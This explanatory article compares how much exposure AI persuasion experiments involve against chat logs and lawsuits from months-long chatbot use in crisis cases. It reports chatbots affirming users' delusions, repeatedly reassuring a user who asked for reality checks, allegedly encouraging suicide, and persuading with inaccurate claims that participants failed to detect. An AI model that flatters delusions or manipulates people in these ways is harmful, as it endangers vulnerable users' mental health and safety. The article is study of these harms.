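# Short AI persuasion experiments and months-long chatbot conversations: does influence grow with exposure?

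## What does "dose" mean when the exposure is a conversation?

Most experiments on AI persuasion give each participant one short conversation with a chatbot and measure how far it changes the person's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. People who came to harm while using chatbots often had far more contact with them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and the largest log contains 121,415 messages. Whether we can learn anything about such people from these experiments depends on how a chatbot's influence changes as exposure grows from minutes to months.

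Chatbots such as ChatGPT, the best known, run on large language models. These programs learn from huge quantities of text to produce a plausible next piece of writing, and developers then train them further to answer users. A "crisis case" is a reported case of delusions, self-harm, suicide or another severe breakdown during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. A delusion is a fixed belief held against the evidence. For example, one of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues read came to believe that they had invented a way to travel faster than light.

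### The parts of a dose

A doctor can state the dose of a drug in milligrams. Outside medicine the word gets slippery. Rowbotham, Conte and Hawe (2019), in *Variation in the operationalisation of dose in implementation of health promotion interventions*, reviewed 130 articles on programmes such as school health lessons and workplace campaigns. Some researchers used "dose" for the amount that staff delivered, others for the amount that participants took in, and a few folded in the quality of the delivery. One definition in their review gives a formula for the total:

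cumulative dosage = length of a session × number of sessions per week × number of weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, for a total exposure of 100 to 200 minutes.

The number of minutes doesn't show how much happens in them. *Defining the Level of Need and Total Intervention Time*, a work on children's speech therapy in Finland, gives the example of a therapist who sees a child for 45 minutes once a week over ten weeks and fits 90 teaching episodes into each session. The child receives 450 minutes of therapy, containing 900 teaching episodes. If the therapist works at half the speed, the minutes stay the same but the episodes drop to 450.

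For a conversation with a chatbot, at least six quantities matter.

Messages are the easiest unit to count. A "turn" is one message from the person plus the chatbot's reply, so seven turns make about fourteen messages. Hackenburg and colleagues report 668,823 chatbot messages over some 91,000 conversations, or about seven replies each, which fits this definition. Messages range in size from a single word to an uploaded document. A count taken from a log can also miss some of what a person read. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, because a user can ask for a fresh reply or edit an earlier message and continue from there, and Moore and colleagues had to pick one branch of each tree for their analysis.

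Minutes measure attention better, but chat logs rarely record them directly. A twenty-minute gap between two messages may mean the person was thinking hard or had gone to make dinner. Some of the logs that Moore and colleagues received, such as the PDFs, had no timestamps.

A session is one sitting, separated from the next by hours or days. An app may list several sessions as one conversation, since a person can reopen the same thread a week later. Spacing is the length of the gaps between sessions. Total span is the time from the start of the exposure to its end, and it depends heavily on which start is chosen. One log in the collection covers 1,006 days from the earliest dated message to the latest, but the person's delusion may have taken up only part of that time.

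The dose also depends on what share of the messages concern the belief in question. In a persuasion experiment the share is close to 100%, because the researchers set the topic. Across the 19 logs, Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The figure is rough, because they labeled the messages with a language model whose labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers. Still, it shows that the length of a log overstates how much of it dealt with a delusion. It is harder to say how much to subtract, because a hundred friendly messages about cooking may have no effect on a belief about physics, or they may build the trust that makes the next flattering reply convincing.

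Two hypothetical users show why one number cannot replace all six. Ana and Ben each exchange 200 messages with a chatbot about a theory that their neighbours are spying on them. Ana does it in one night, from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., while Ben does it over a month, in twenty sessions of ten messages. Ana doesn't sleep or hear from anyone else while the theory grows. Ben sleeps between sessions, talks to his sister, and has time to forget half of what he read. But he also returns to the theory nineteen times, and by the end of the month opening the chat may have become a habit. Their exposure is equal if measured in messages, but Ben's is twenty times Ana's if measured in sessions. Messages per hour would make Ana's night look far heavier than anything in Ben's month.

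### How an experiment measures an effect

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can raise support for free bus travel. They recruit 2,000 people and ask each to rate their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign half to talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for free buses, and half to a control group that has no such conversation. Everybody rates the policy again. If the average is now 58 among those who had the conversation and 50 in the control group, the effect is 8 percentage points. A percentage point here is one step on the 0–100 scale, not one percent of people changing their minds.

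The control group is needed because ratings also change for other reasons, such as people reading the news or answering a question differently the second time. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them. Hackenburg and colleagues used this design with three statements per political issue, and adjusted for each person's starting attitude to make the estimate more precise.

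An average shift of eight points could mean that all 1,000 people who talked to the chatbot moved by 8 points, or that 100 of them moved by 80 and the other 900 did not move. The two results may be equally useful to an election campaign, but anyone worried about rare and severe reactions would want to know which one occurred.

A crisis case has no comparable measure. Nobody asked the person to rate the belief before the first message, and we can't observe how the same months would have gone without a chatbot. Moore and colleagues worked from the logs and from what participants told them, without official diagnoses or records of mental health outcomes. The outcomes also differ in kind, because a suicide or a lost marriage can't be placed on a scale from 0 to 100 the way a change in someone's opinion of bus fares can.

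### Three possible curves

A dose-response curve shows how the size of an effect depends on the amount of exposure. Rowbotham and colleagues warn that the word "dose" tends to suggest a straight line, on which more exposure always has more effect, but other shapes are possible. The table below compares three invented curves. In each, the first conversation moves a person by 5 points, and the curves differ after that. The number of conversations is *d*.

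| Curve | Formula | After 1 conversation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 5 × *d* | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Levelling off | 20 × *d* ÷ (*d* + 3) | 5 | 15.4 | 19.4 |
| Rising, then falling | 5 × *d* × e^(−(*d* − 1)/10) | 5 | 20.3 | 0.0 |

On the proportional curve, a hundred times the exposure gives a hundred times the effect. This cannot hold for long on a scale that ends at 100, because a person who starts at 50 reaches the top by the tenth conversation. The curve still describes a real worry that each conversation shifts a person about as much as the one before until they are entirely convinced. If that were right, even a modest effect in a nine-minute experiment would be alarming.

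If the curve levels off, a hundred times the exposure gives about four times the effect. Most of the effect comes early, perhaps because the person soon hears the best arguments. Short experiments would then be a fair guide to heavy use, and an extreme breakdown after months of chatting would need a further explanation, such as an illness or a change in the chatbot's behaviour over that time.

Influence could rise and then fall if a person gets bored or irritated, or begins to notice the chatbot's mistakes. Someone with a hundred times the exposure of a short experiment would then end up where they started, and the experiment would exaggerate the lasting influence.

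A study that measures only one conversation cannot distinguish these curves, since they all pass through the same 5 points. The curve could also take other shapes, such as staying flat for weeks and then climbing steeply. The average curve may also differ from an individual's. For example, the average can level off while the curves for a few people keep rising.

The unit on the horizontal axis also matters. Ana and Ben sit at the same point if the axis counts messages, but at quite different points if it counts sessions. Kirk and colleagues report curves that rise and then fall, but their "dose" is how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with its user. They varied this in five steps from −1 to +1, and people found the chatbot most engaging at +0.5. The researchers call the amount of conversation "exposure". Their curves therefore show that a chatbot can be too warm,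 but leave open whether a user can spend too many hours talking to it.

### Assigned and chosen exposure

To draw any of these curves from data, researchers need people with different amounts of exposure, and the reason their exposure differs matters a great deal. Exposure is *assigned* when the experimenter sets the amount, usually at random, and *chosen* when the person decides. With random assignment, people who had ten conversations resemble people who had one in every other respect, so a difference in their beliefs must come from the conversations or from chance. With chosen exposure, heavy users may have differed from light users from the start, for example by being lonelier or already half convinced.

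Researchers studying other programmes ran into this problem long ago. *Evaluating dose delivered of a behavioral intervention for childhood obesity prevention* reanalyses a year-long trial in which participants took up different amounts of the programme. Five to six hours of face-to-face sessions, followed by months of phone calls, was associated with the lowest body mass index scores at the end of the year. But participants chose how much to take up, which is one reason the researchers give for treating the result as a hypothesis for future randomised studies.

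Many chatbot studies mix assigned and chosen exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to have a persuasive conversation, so the evidence for the effect of having one is solid. But participants partly chose the length, since they could stop after two turns and still be paid, or continue for up to ten. People who stayed longer may have been more open to the argument from the beginning, so a difference between them and those who stopped early may not be due to the extra turns.

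Kirk and colleagues ran one trial with a month of conversations and another with a single conversation. They randomized which version of the chatbot people got within each trial, but not which trial people entered. They therefore don't treat differences between the trials as causal, even though the participants came from the same pool and did not choose their own amount of exposure. The 19 people in the chat logs chose all of their exposure themselves.

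Random assignment controls only what a person is offered. Rowbotham and colleagues found that researchers commonly distinguish this "dose delivered" from the "dose received", meaning how far people actually engage with what they get. In some fields the two are closely related. *The dose of behavioral interventions to prevent and treat childhood obesity* compares the planned dose with the received dose in the 41 studies that allowed it and finds a correlation of 0.95. The gap may be larger with a chatbot, which can deliver six paragraphs in a few seconds whether or not the person reads past the second.

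### What one conversation carries into the next

Unlike a pill, which contains no record of earlier pills, a conversation with a chatbot can include earlier exposure in two ways.

The more basic route is context, the earlier text that a model takes in when it writes its next reply. This normally includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far. During a chat, the user's messages ordinarily change this input but not the model itself. When Ana reaches her hundredth turn, the input can include her whole night's conversation, with every earlier reply that agreed with her about the neighbours. Ben opens a new conversation each time, so unless the chatbot has some way to carry over earlier chats, it starts without them, though Ben still remembers them.

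Stored memory carries information from one conversation to the next, and the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows one way to build it. For half of the participants, a second language model summarised each day's conversation, noting facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, advice the chatbot had given, and anything the chatbot had said about its own identity. Weekly summaries then combined the daily ones. The researchers added these summaries to the system prompt, so the chatbot had them from the start of the next conversation. For the other half, every conversation started fresh. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those whose chatbot had none.

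Some users manually carry context from one conversation to the next. One person in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into successive new conversations, revising it as they went. Others devised rituals and coded phrases to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot.

For Ben, then, twenty sessions with stored memory and twenty without it are different treatments, even if the messages, minutes and gaps match exactly. Any change that builds up over the month without stored memory is in Ben, not the chatbot, whereas stored memory can also put his theory about the neighbours in the chatbot's instructions before he types a word.

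## How far apart are the experiments and the crisis cases in exposure?

In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations averaged about seven turns, or fourteen messages. The best message counts for crisis cases come from the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues analysed. The median log contains 12,062 messages, about 860 times as many as the average experimental conversation. But this ratio compares one conversation about one political issue with everything a person and a chatbot wrote to each other over more than two years.

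### The 19 chat logs

The research team, led from Stanford University, collected chat logs in two ways. From September 2025 to January 2026, it ran an online survey where people could describe their experience and upload their chats, and advertised it on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. It also received logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The project removed names and other identifiers before passing the logs on. Family members shared some of the logs, and one of the 19 participants had died by suicide.

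The survey invited people to help study how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm, so it mostly attracted people who already suspected that one had. The researchers then left out logs in languages other than English, files that were hard to process, and logs without signs of delusion. This selection suits a study of what happens inside a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a person and a chatbot keep affirming and extending a false belief, but it makes the logs a poor guide to how much exposure a spiral needs. Heavy users who came to no harm are missing, and someone who had a breakdown after forty messages may be less likely to join a support community or to think their chats worth sending in. About 81% of the chats also involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, and the same amount of conversation with another model might have had different effects.

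The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The table lists them from largest to smallest. The last column shows the number of messages in each log divided by the number of days between its first and last dated messages.

| Messages | Conversations | Longest conversation | Median conversation | Days spanned | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121,415 | 984 | 1,418 | 31 | 583 | 208 |
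| 67,759 | 323 | 5,067 | 106 | 567 | 120 |
| 32,353 | 83 | 1,161 | 196 | 522 | 62 |
| 28,622 | 551 | 1,424 | 8 | 391 | 73 |
| 25,657 | 527 | 1,542 | 6 | 346 | 74 |
| 25,197 | 351 | 1,306 | 19 | 444 | 57 |
| 17,952 | 624 | 706 | 8.5 | 1,006 | 18 |
| 17,371 | 154 | 1,212 | 24 | 929 | 19 |
| 14,908 | 455 | 1,256 | 8 | 884 | 17 |
| 12,062 | 356 | 561 | 12 | 801 | 15 |
| 8,927 | 119 | 634 | 33 | – | – |
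| 5,677 | 120 | 1,054 | 11 | 882 | 6 |
| 5,311 | 50 | 625 | 11.5 | – | – |
| 4,945 | 59 | 744 | 26 | – | – |
| 1,302 | 1 | 1,302 | 1,302 | – | – |
| 797 | 1 | 797 | 797 | – | – |
| 749 | 1 | 749 | 749 | – | – |
| 433 | 1 | 433 | 433 | – | – |
| 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 | – | – |

The largest log is 971 times the size of the smallest, a wider gap than the one between the median log and an experimental chat. But even the smallest log, at 125 messages, is about six times as long as a ten-turn experimental chat.

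One person supplied 31% of all the messages, and the top two supplied 48%, so any percentage that Moore and colleagues give for the whole collection depends heavily on those two people. Their logs also raise the average to 20,609 messages per participant. The median of 12,062 is a better guide to a typical log because it would stay the same if the largest log were ten times as big.

### Many conversations, some of them very long

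A typical conversation in the logs is no longer than one in an experiment. The median across all 4,761 conversations is 14 messages, equal to the experiments' seven turns. People in the logs had more exposure because they had many conversations, a minority of which went on far longer.

The participant with 12,062 messages had about 860 times the experimental fourteen, mostly because of the number of conversations. There were 356, averaging 34 messages each, or 2.42 times the experimental length, and 356 × 2.42 gives the ratio of about 860. The third-largest log has only 83 conversations, but they average 390 messages each, or 28 times the experimental length. The first participant's use looks more like Ben's month of short sessions, while the third-largest log is closer to Ana's single night.

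The longer conversations contain nearly all of the messages in the collection. Half of the conversations have 14 messages or fewer, so together they can contain at most about 33,000 messages, less than 9% of the total.

Ten of the 19 participants had at least one conversation of more than 1,000 messages. The longest had 5,067 messages, as many as 362 experimental conversations combined. One very long conversation may affect a person differently from hundreds of short ones with the same total number of messages, because earlier replies stay in the context of a single thread.

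The logs don't show a simple pattern of conversations lengthening as a person got more deeply involved. Moore and colleagues recorded where each participant's longest conversation fell in their history, and in 12 of the 14 logs with more than one conversation it came in the first half. The 5,067-message conversation came 1.5% of the way through that participant's history. Some participants may have gone back to asking for recipes and help with emails after the crisis passed, which would place the longest conversation nearer the start of the record.

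### Ordinary use inside the totals

The 11 ChatGPT logs with dates span 346 to 1,006 days, with a median of 583, but a log can begin long before any trouble does.

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025 and sent it about 2.5 billion messages a day. That is roughly 3.6 messages a day per weekly user, or about 7 counting replies, as the log totals do. In these logs, the participant with 12,062 messages averaged 15 a day, only about twice as many as the average weekly user. Another participant averaged 6, slightly fewer than the average user.

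An average user who kept up that mid-2025 rate for 801 days would send about 5,700 messages, roughly 400 times the exposure of a person in an experiment. So a large part of the gap is between the experiments and ordinary long-term use, whether or not that use leads to harm. The comparison is loose, because a few very heavy users raise the general average and because a daily rate doesn't show bursts. Someone who averages 15 messages a day could have sent a thousand in one week. Six of the 11 dated logs in the table average more than 50 messages a day, and the largest averages 208, nearly thirty times the average user's rate.

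We can also count only the messages that concern a delusion. If the 15.5% share of delusional thinking among user messages applied to both sides of the conversation in the median log, about 1,870 messages would remain, or 134 times the fourteen experimental messages. But a message such as "check the units in step three" may show no delusion by itself but still belong to an exchange about a faster-than-light engine. A broader group of labels also includes messages in which the chatbot claims to be conscious or describes its own awakening. Averaged across participants, more than 45% of all messages fall into that group, which would leave about 5,400 messages, or some 390 times the experimental amount.

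Both percentages may be too high. The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and checked it against human readers on 280 randomly chosen message-label pairs. The model marked the label as fitting the message in 49 pairs, while a majority of the human readers did so in only 25. The check pooled all 28 labels, so the error for delusional thinking alone could be smaller or larger.

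Another way to leave out ordinary use is to look only at the five logs that hold a single conversation, since these participants may have sent in only the conversation they were worried about. The median of these logs is 749 messages, about 54 times the experimental amount. But the participants may also have had related conversations that they didn't submit. If we drop these five logs as incomplete, the median of the remaining 14 rises to about 17,700 messages, or about 1,260 times the experimental amount.

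Other omissions also make the true exposure larger than the logged exposure. Moore and colleagues note that a log often doesn't cover a person's full chatbot history. People delete conversations, change accounts or use a second chatbot. The exact multiple is uncertain, but even the figure of 54 is far outside the range that an experiment with a ten-turn limit can test.

### Timelines from lawsuits and the press

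Court complaints and press reports contain fewer message counts than the logs, but they often include when the trouble began. Their figures need more caution because a lawyer suing a chatbot company has good reason to count the most intense weeks, and some of the full transcripts are not public. Several participants in the study by Moore and colleagues had also shared their logs with journalists, so the logs and the press coverage may partly describe the same people.

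Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old in Ontario, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for everyday tasks such as emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain the number pi. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he and the chatbot had developed a revolutionary mathematical theory that could break the encryption protecting payments. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) against OpenAI alleges that he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days, which is more than 14 hours a day. It also alleges that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times in four weeks and that it reassured him each time. He began to abandon the belief after he described his discoveries to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that they were true close to zero.

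A researcher given Brooks's whole chat history would have had about two years of conversations, but according to his lawyers, the delusion lasted for only about a month of that time.

Austin Gordon's use of ChatGPT lasted longer still and changed more gradually. He started in early 2023, more than two and a half years before he died by suicide in October 2025, aged 40. Cole (2026), in *Tell Everyone*, reconstructs the timeline from his mother's lawsuit against OpenAI and an interview with his former partner. At first he mostly asked the chatbot for silly stories or tested it with questions such as how much a rhinoceros weighs. By late 2024 he and the chatbot had nicknames for each other, according to the complaint, and in the months before his death he confided in it about a break-up. No single date separates the playful use from the emotional reliance that his mother alleges. Cole also mentions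 another suit with a far shorter timeline, in which a father claims that his 17-year-old son talked to ChatGPT about suicide for a month before the son died.

Christian Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, reportedly used ChatGPT for about six months. *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) traces her use from December 2024, when she wanted help with emails and expenses, to her death in June 2025. Her family alleges that ChatGPT fed her religious delusions and encouraged her suicide. OpenAI disputes the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Told Woman She Had to Die*.

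Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In the *First Amended Complaint*, his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC, allege that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. "Chat" could mean a message, an exchange or a separate conversation. Three hundred separate conversations a day would mean a new one every five minutes around the clock, so the lawyers probably mean messages or exchanges. If they are counting messages from both sides, 300 a day is about as many as in 21 experimental conversations.

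Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm. The lawyers put the total in the thousands, so the flagged messages appear to be a small part, just as delusional messages are a small part of the logs. However, an automatic flag can miss conversations that refer to self-harm only indirectly. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and, according to PolitiFact, describes the published excerpts as selective. It submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal, so outsiders can't check the daily counts.

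Jacob Irwin, who is also suing OpenAI, came to believe that he had made a discovery about bending time. Good Morning America reports his claim that he went from using ChatGPT 10 to 15 times a day to sending over 1,400 messages within 48 hours. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, seven turns took nine minutes, or about 1.3 minutes each. At that pace, Irwin would have spent about 30 hours of those two days in conversation if he wrote all 1,400 messages himself, or about 15 hours if the count includes the chatbot's replies.

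Some well-known cases lack such numbers. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died after using Gemini, and his father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that the chatbot pushed his son towards violence and then suicide. NDTV's *ChatGPT Convinced Alabama Woman Her Soul Was Within Its System* (2026) outlines the claims but doesn't give Gavalas's message count or how long he used Gemini, so his case can't help with the comparison.

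### Messages, hours and months side by side

The table below compares the experiments with the cases. For Raine, Madison and Gordon, the time runs from first reported or regular use to death, so it includes the ordinary use at the beginning.

| Who | Messages | Sessions or conversations | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, average participant | about 7 turns | 1 session | 9 minutes | experiment |
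| Kirk and colleagues, month-long trial | – | 20 sessions | 100–200 minutes | experiment |
| Smallest of the 19 logs | 125 | 1 conversation | – | log data |
| Median log | 12,062 | 356 conversations | 801 days | log data |
| Largest log | 121,415 | 984 conversations | 583 days | log data |
| Allan Brooks | – | – | over 300 hours in 21 days | court allegation |
| Adam Raine | over 300 "chats" a day by April 2025 | – | about 7 months | court allegation |
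| Jacob Irwin | over 1,400 in 48 hours | – | – | press report of a court allegation |
| Christian Madison | – | – | about 6 months | press report |
| Austin Gordon | – | – | over 2½ years | press report |

The size of the gap depends on both the experiment and the unit. At 1.3 minutes a turn, the median log represents about 130 hours of conversation, roughly 40 to 80 times the total in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. The gap shrinks further if we count sittings. The median log has 356 conversations, about 18 times the trial's 20 sessions, although one logged conversation can span several sittings and one sitting can include several conversations.

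The month-long trial comes much closer to the crisis cases than a single chat does, particularly in how often people came back. The biggest remaining difference is in how long people talked each day. Brooks's lawyers allege an average of more than 14 hours a day, while Kirk and colleagues asked participants for ten minutes at most. At ten minutes every weekday, a participant would need almost seven years to reach the 300 hours that Brooks allegedly spent in three weeks.

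## What does one conversation do, and does a longer one do more?

Persuasion experiments have established the effect of a single short conversation fairly well. How that effect changes with more exposure is much less certain, even between the second and tenth turns of a conversation.

### How far one conversation moves people

In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot shifted agreement with a political statement by 9.4 percentage points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with it beforehand. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version that was probably the same size but was trained differently. The researchers also searched for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, and estimated an effect of 15.9 points for those. All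 of these conversations were limited to two to ten turns, so the effect can rise by more than half even when the permitted length stays the same.

Votes are harder to shift than opinions on policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which people were randomly assigned to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were about 10 points. One possible reason for the difference is that Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Donald Trump many times. If so, exposure includes what people heard before an experiment,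 and a conversation has less effect when its subject is already familiar.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated one of ten British policy statements, then had a text conversation with a person or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Conversations could again run from two to ten turns, with a median of six turns and 14 minutes.

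The AI models moved people by about 13 points. Crowd workers moved them by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, reached 8.3 after an average of eight hours of paid research. When 43 of them returned after coaching against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7. Among the participants who also answered a later survey, the immediate effect was 12.9 points for AI and 7.3 for all the human persuaders together. The human average includes the crowd workers, so it understates how close the best-prepared people came to the AI.

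In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with the control group, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. So a single conversation can change what people do as well as their answers on a rating scale, at least when little money is at stake.

### A conversation against a single written message

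A short written message is about the least exposure that researchers test, so comparing it with a conversation gives a rough idea of what more exposure adds. In two of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message and others talk to the model that wrote it. The conversation moved people 2.9 points (41%) further than the message with GPT-4o, and 3.6 points (52%) further with GPT-4.5.

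Those percentages imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. Most people can read the 200-word message in about a minute, while the conversations lasted around nine minutes. The conversation therefore took about nine times as long but had only about one and a half times the effect, which looks far more like an effect that levels off with time than one that grows in proportion to it. However, the two treatments differed in more than time, because the conversation also contained more words and more facts, and the chatbot could answer a person's objections.

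Other researchers have found little benefit from interaction. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared a single generic message with messages tailored to the reader and interactive exchanges. All of them shifted attitudes, but the interactive exchanges did not do much better than the generic message.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with 266 Americans and 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. One group read a fixed statement against their view, a second debated the topic with a chatbot, and a third debated it with a chatbot that knew their background and opinions. On a five-point scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.75 points after the statement, 0.87 after the standard chatbot and 0.93 after the personalised one. Differences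 this small between the groups could easily be due to chance.

Sample size explains much of the apparent conflict. The standard chatbot's advantage over the statement was 0.12 points (standard error 0.17, 95% confidence interval about −0.22 to 0.46). An advantage of 41% or 52% over the statement would be 0.31 or 0.39 points, both inside that interval. With about 80 people in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish no benefit from conversation from a benefit as large as the one in the bigger experiments. Argyle and colleagues also had a much smaller sample than Hackenburg and colleagues, so their comparison may have the same problem.

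The experiments also differ in ways that could shrink a real benefit of conversation. Jiang and colleagues kept everybody on the topic for at least ten minutes, and people who read the statement could search the web and had to write a note. In the larger experiments, people who read the 200-word message had no such time to reflect. Some of the advantage of conversation in those experiments may come from spending nine minutes thinking about the issue, whether the partner is a person or an AI.

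The chatbot in the smaller experiment was also a poor advocate. It started opposed to the participant, but its position moved towards theirs by an average of 1.2 points on the five-point scale, more than participants' own positions moved. A chatbot that concedes like this is unlikely to persuade many people. This problem is hard to see in the measure of opinion change, which ignores direction and so counts someone who hardened their view in reaction to the chatbot the same as someone who gave way.

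Topic and model are less convincing explanations. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4o, one of the two models that showed a clear advantage for conversation in the larger experiments. The advantage with GPT-4.5 came from an experiment that drew on almost 700 political issues, so it can't depend on a few unusual topics.

The style of the conversation may matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their chatbots different instructions. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points. Those told to supply facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points. Those told to draw out the person's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing, were less persuasive than either. A conversation that encourages reflection but adds few new facts might therefore do no better than a good paragraph.

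### More turns, more words or more facts?

In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues came closest to separating the number of turns from the amount of content. They randomly assigned some participants to an AI that had to write at the length and speed of a debater. Its replies averaged 55 words and arrived after a minute and a half, whereas the unrestricted AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. The number of turns was nearly the same for both AIs. The table compares them with the coached debaters.

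| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before a reply | Turns | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | 6.5 | about 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 6.4 | about 12 | 4.2 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.7 | about 5 | 4.1 points lower |

Over the same number of turns, the unrestricted AI wrote around 1,900 words in an average conversation and the restricted AI around 350. The extra words raised the effect from a little under 10 points to about 14. Measuring exposure in turns would miss this difference in length, and measuring it in minutes would also be misleading, because a participant spent about ten minutes of a restricted conversation waiting for replies.

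The restriction changed both the length and the speed of the replies, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but participants' ratings of their partner offer a clue. The restriction lowered ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much participants had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 or 7 points. This suggests that participants noticed the loss of information more than the loss of rapport.

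Facts also predicted persuasion when the researchers compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects. The fit is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 would add as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. Persuasion would keep rising with more claims, but each further claim would add less. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two AIs because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims, and persuaders who offer many facts may also be better in other ways.

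The coached debaters don't fit the pattern perfectly, because they matched the restricted AI with fewer than half as many claims and in fewer turns. They may have chosen better arguments, or made persuasive points that can't be fact-checked, such as an appeal to fairness.

Claims didn't need to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was 0.05. This matters for longer conversations because a chatbot can keep making claims long after it has run out of good ones.

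A chatbot might also gain influence over a long conversation by learning about the person, but so far there is little sign of this within one session. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave chatbots personal information in advance, such as the participant's initial attitude and their reasons for it, the effect rose by an average of only 0.4 points. However, knowing someone's age and opinion on housing policy differs from knowing what they fear or whom they have fallen out with, and a chatbot has little use for that more intimate knowledge in an experiment about housing.

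### When during a conversation do people change their minds?

If people rate their belief only before and after a conversation, researchers can't tell whether it changed at the first reply or the last. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after every chatbot message. The chatbot, GPT-5, argued against each participant's initial position on statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", and most conversations had four turns. The first author, Jared Moore, also led the study of the 19 chat logs.

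The researchers used a clustering program to group 84 people by how their belief changed during the conversation. In one group, 44 people ended on average only about 4 points closer to the chatbot's position. The other 40 moved a long way early in the conversation, then drifted part of the way back and settled about 44 points closer on average. The average over all 84 people, about 23 points, is far from the average of either group.

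The clustering doesn't show that people come in two types, because a clustering program produces groups even if people vary smoothly. Moore and colleagues say that their groups mostly reflect how far people moved overall. The drift back could mean that people thought of objections after the first surprise, but very high ratings also tend to be followed by less extreme ones because ratings are noisy. Asking people the same question after every message may also push them to settle on an answer and stick to it.

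In some more personal conversations, 106 participants named a real decision in their own lives, and the chatbot argued about a statement such as "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role." This moved them significantly more than a conversation on an unrelated topic did. These chats could run from two to ten turns, but we can't tell what the extra turns added, because the topics also differed and the researchers collected data from some of the groups at different times.

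*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a similar five-turn experiment, which mainly tested whether people accept an argument more readily when they see another AI accept it. In the control condition, people's acceptance rose significantly between the first and second turns, but did not change significantly from one turn to the next after that. Acceptance may have leveled off, or it may have kept rising slowly and steadily in steps too small for the experiment to detect.

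To track opinions during longer debates, Jiang and colleagues had a language model read each pair of consecutive messages from a participant and label whether their stance had changed. Participants did not rate their own opinions along the way. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 90% of the labels for participants and chatbots were correct. The share of messages showing a change fell by about 1.6 percentage points per turn, and changes were rare from the 21st turn onwards.

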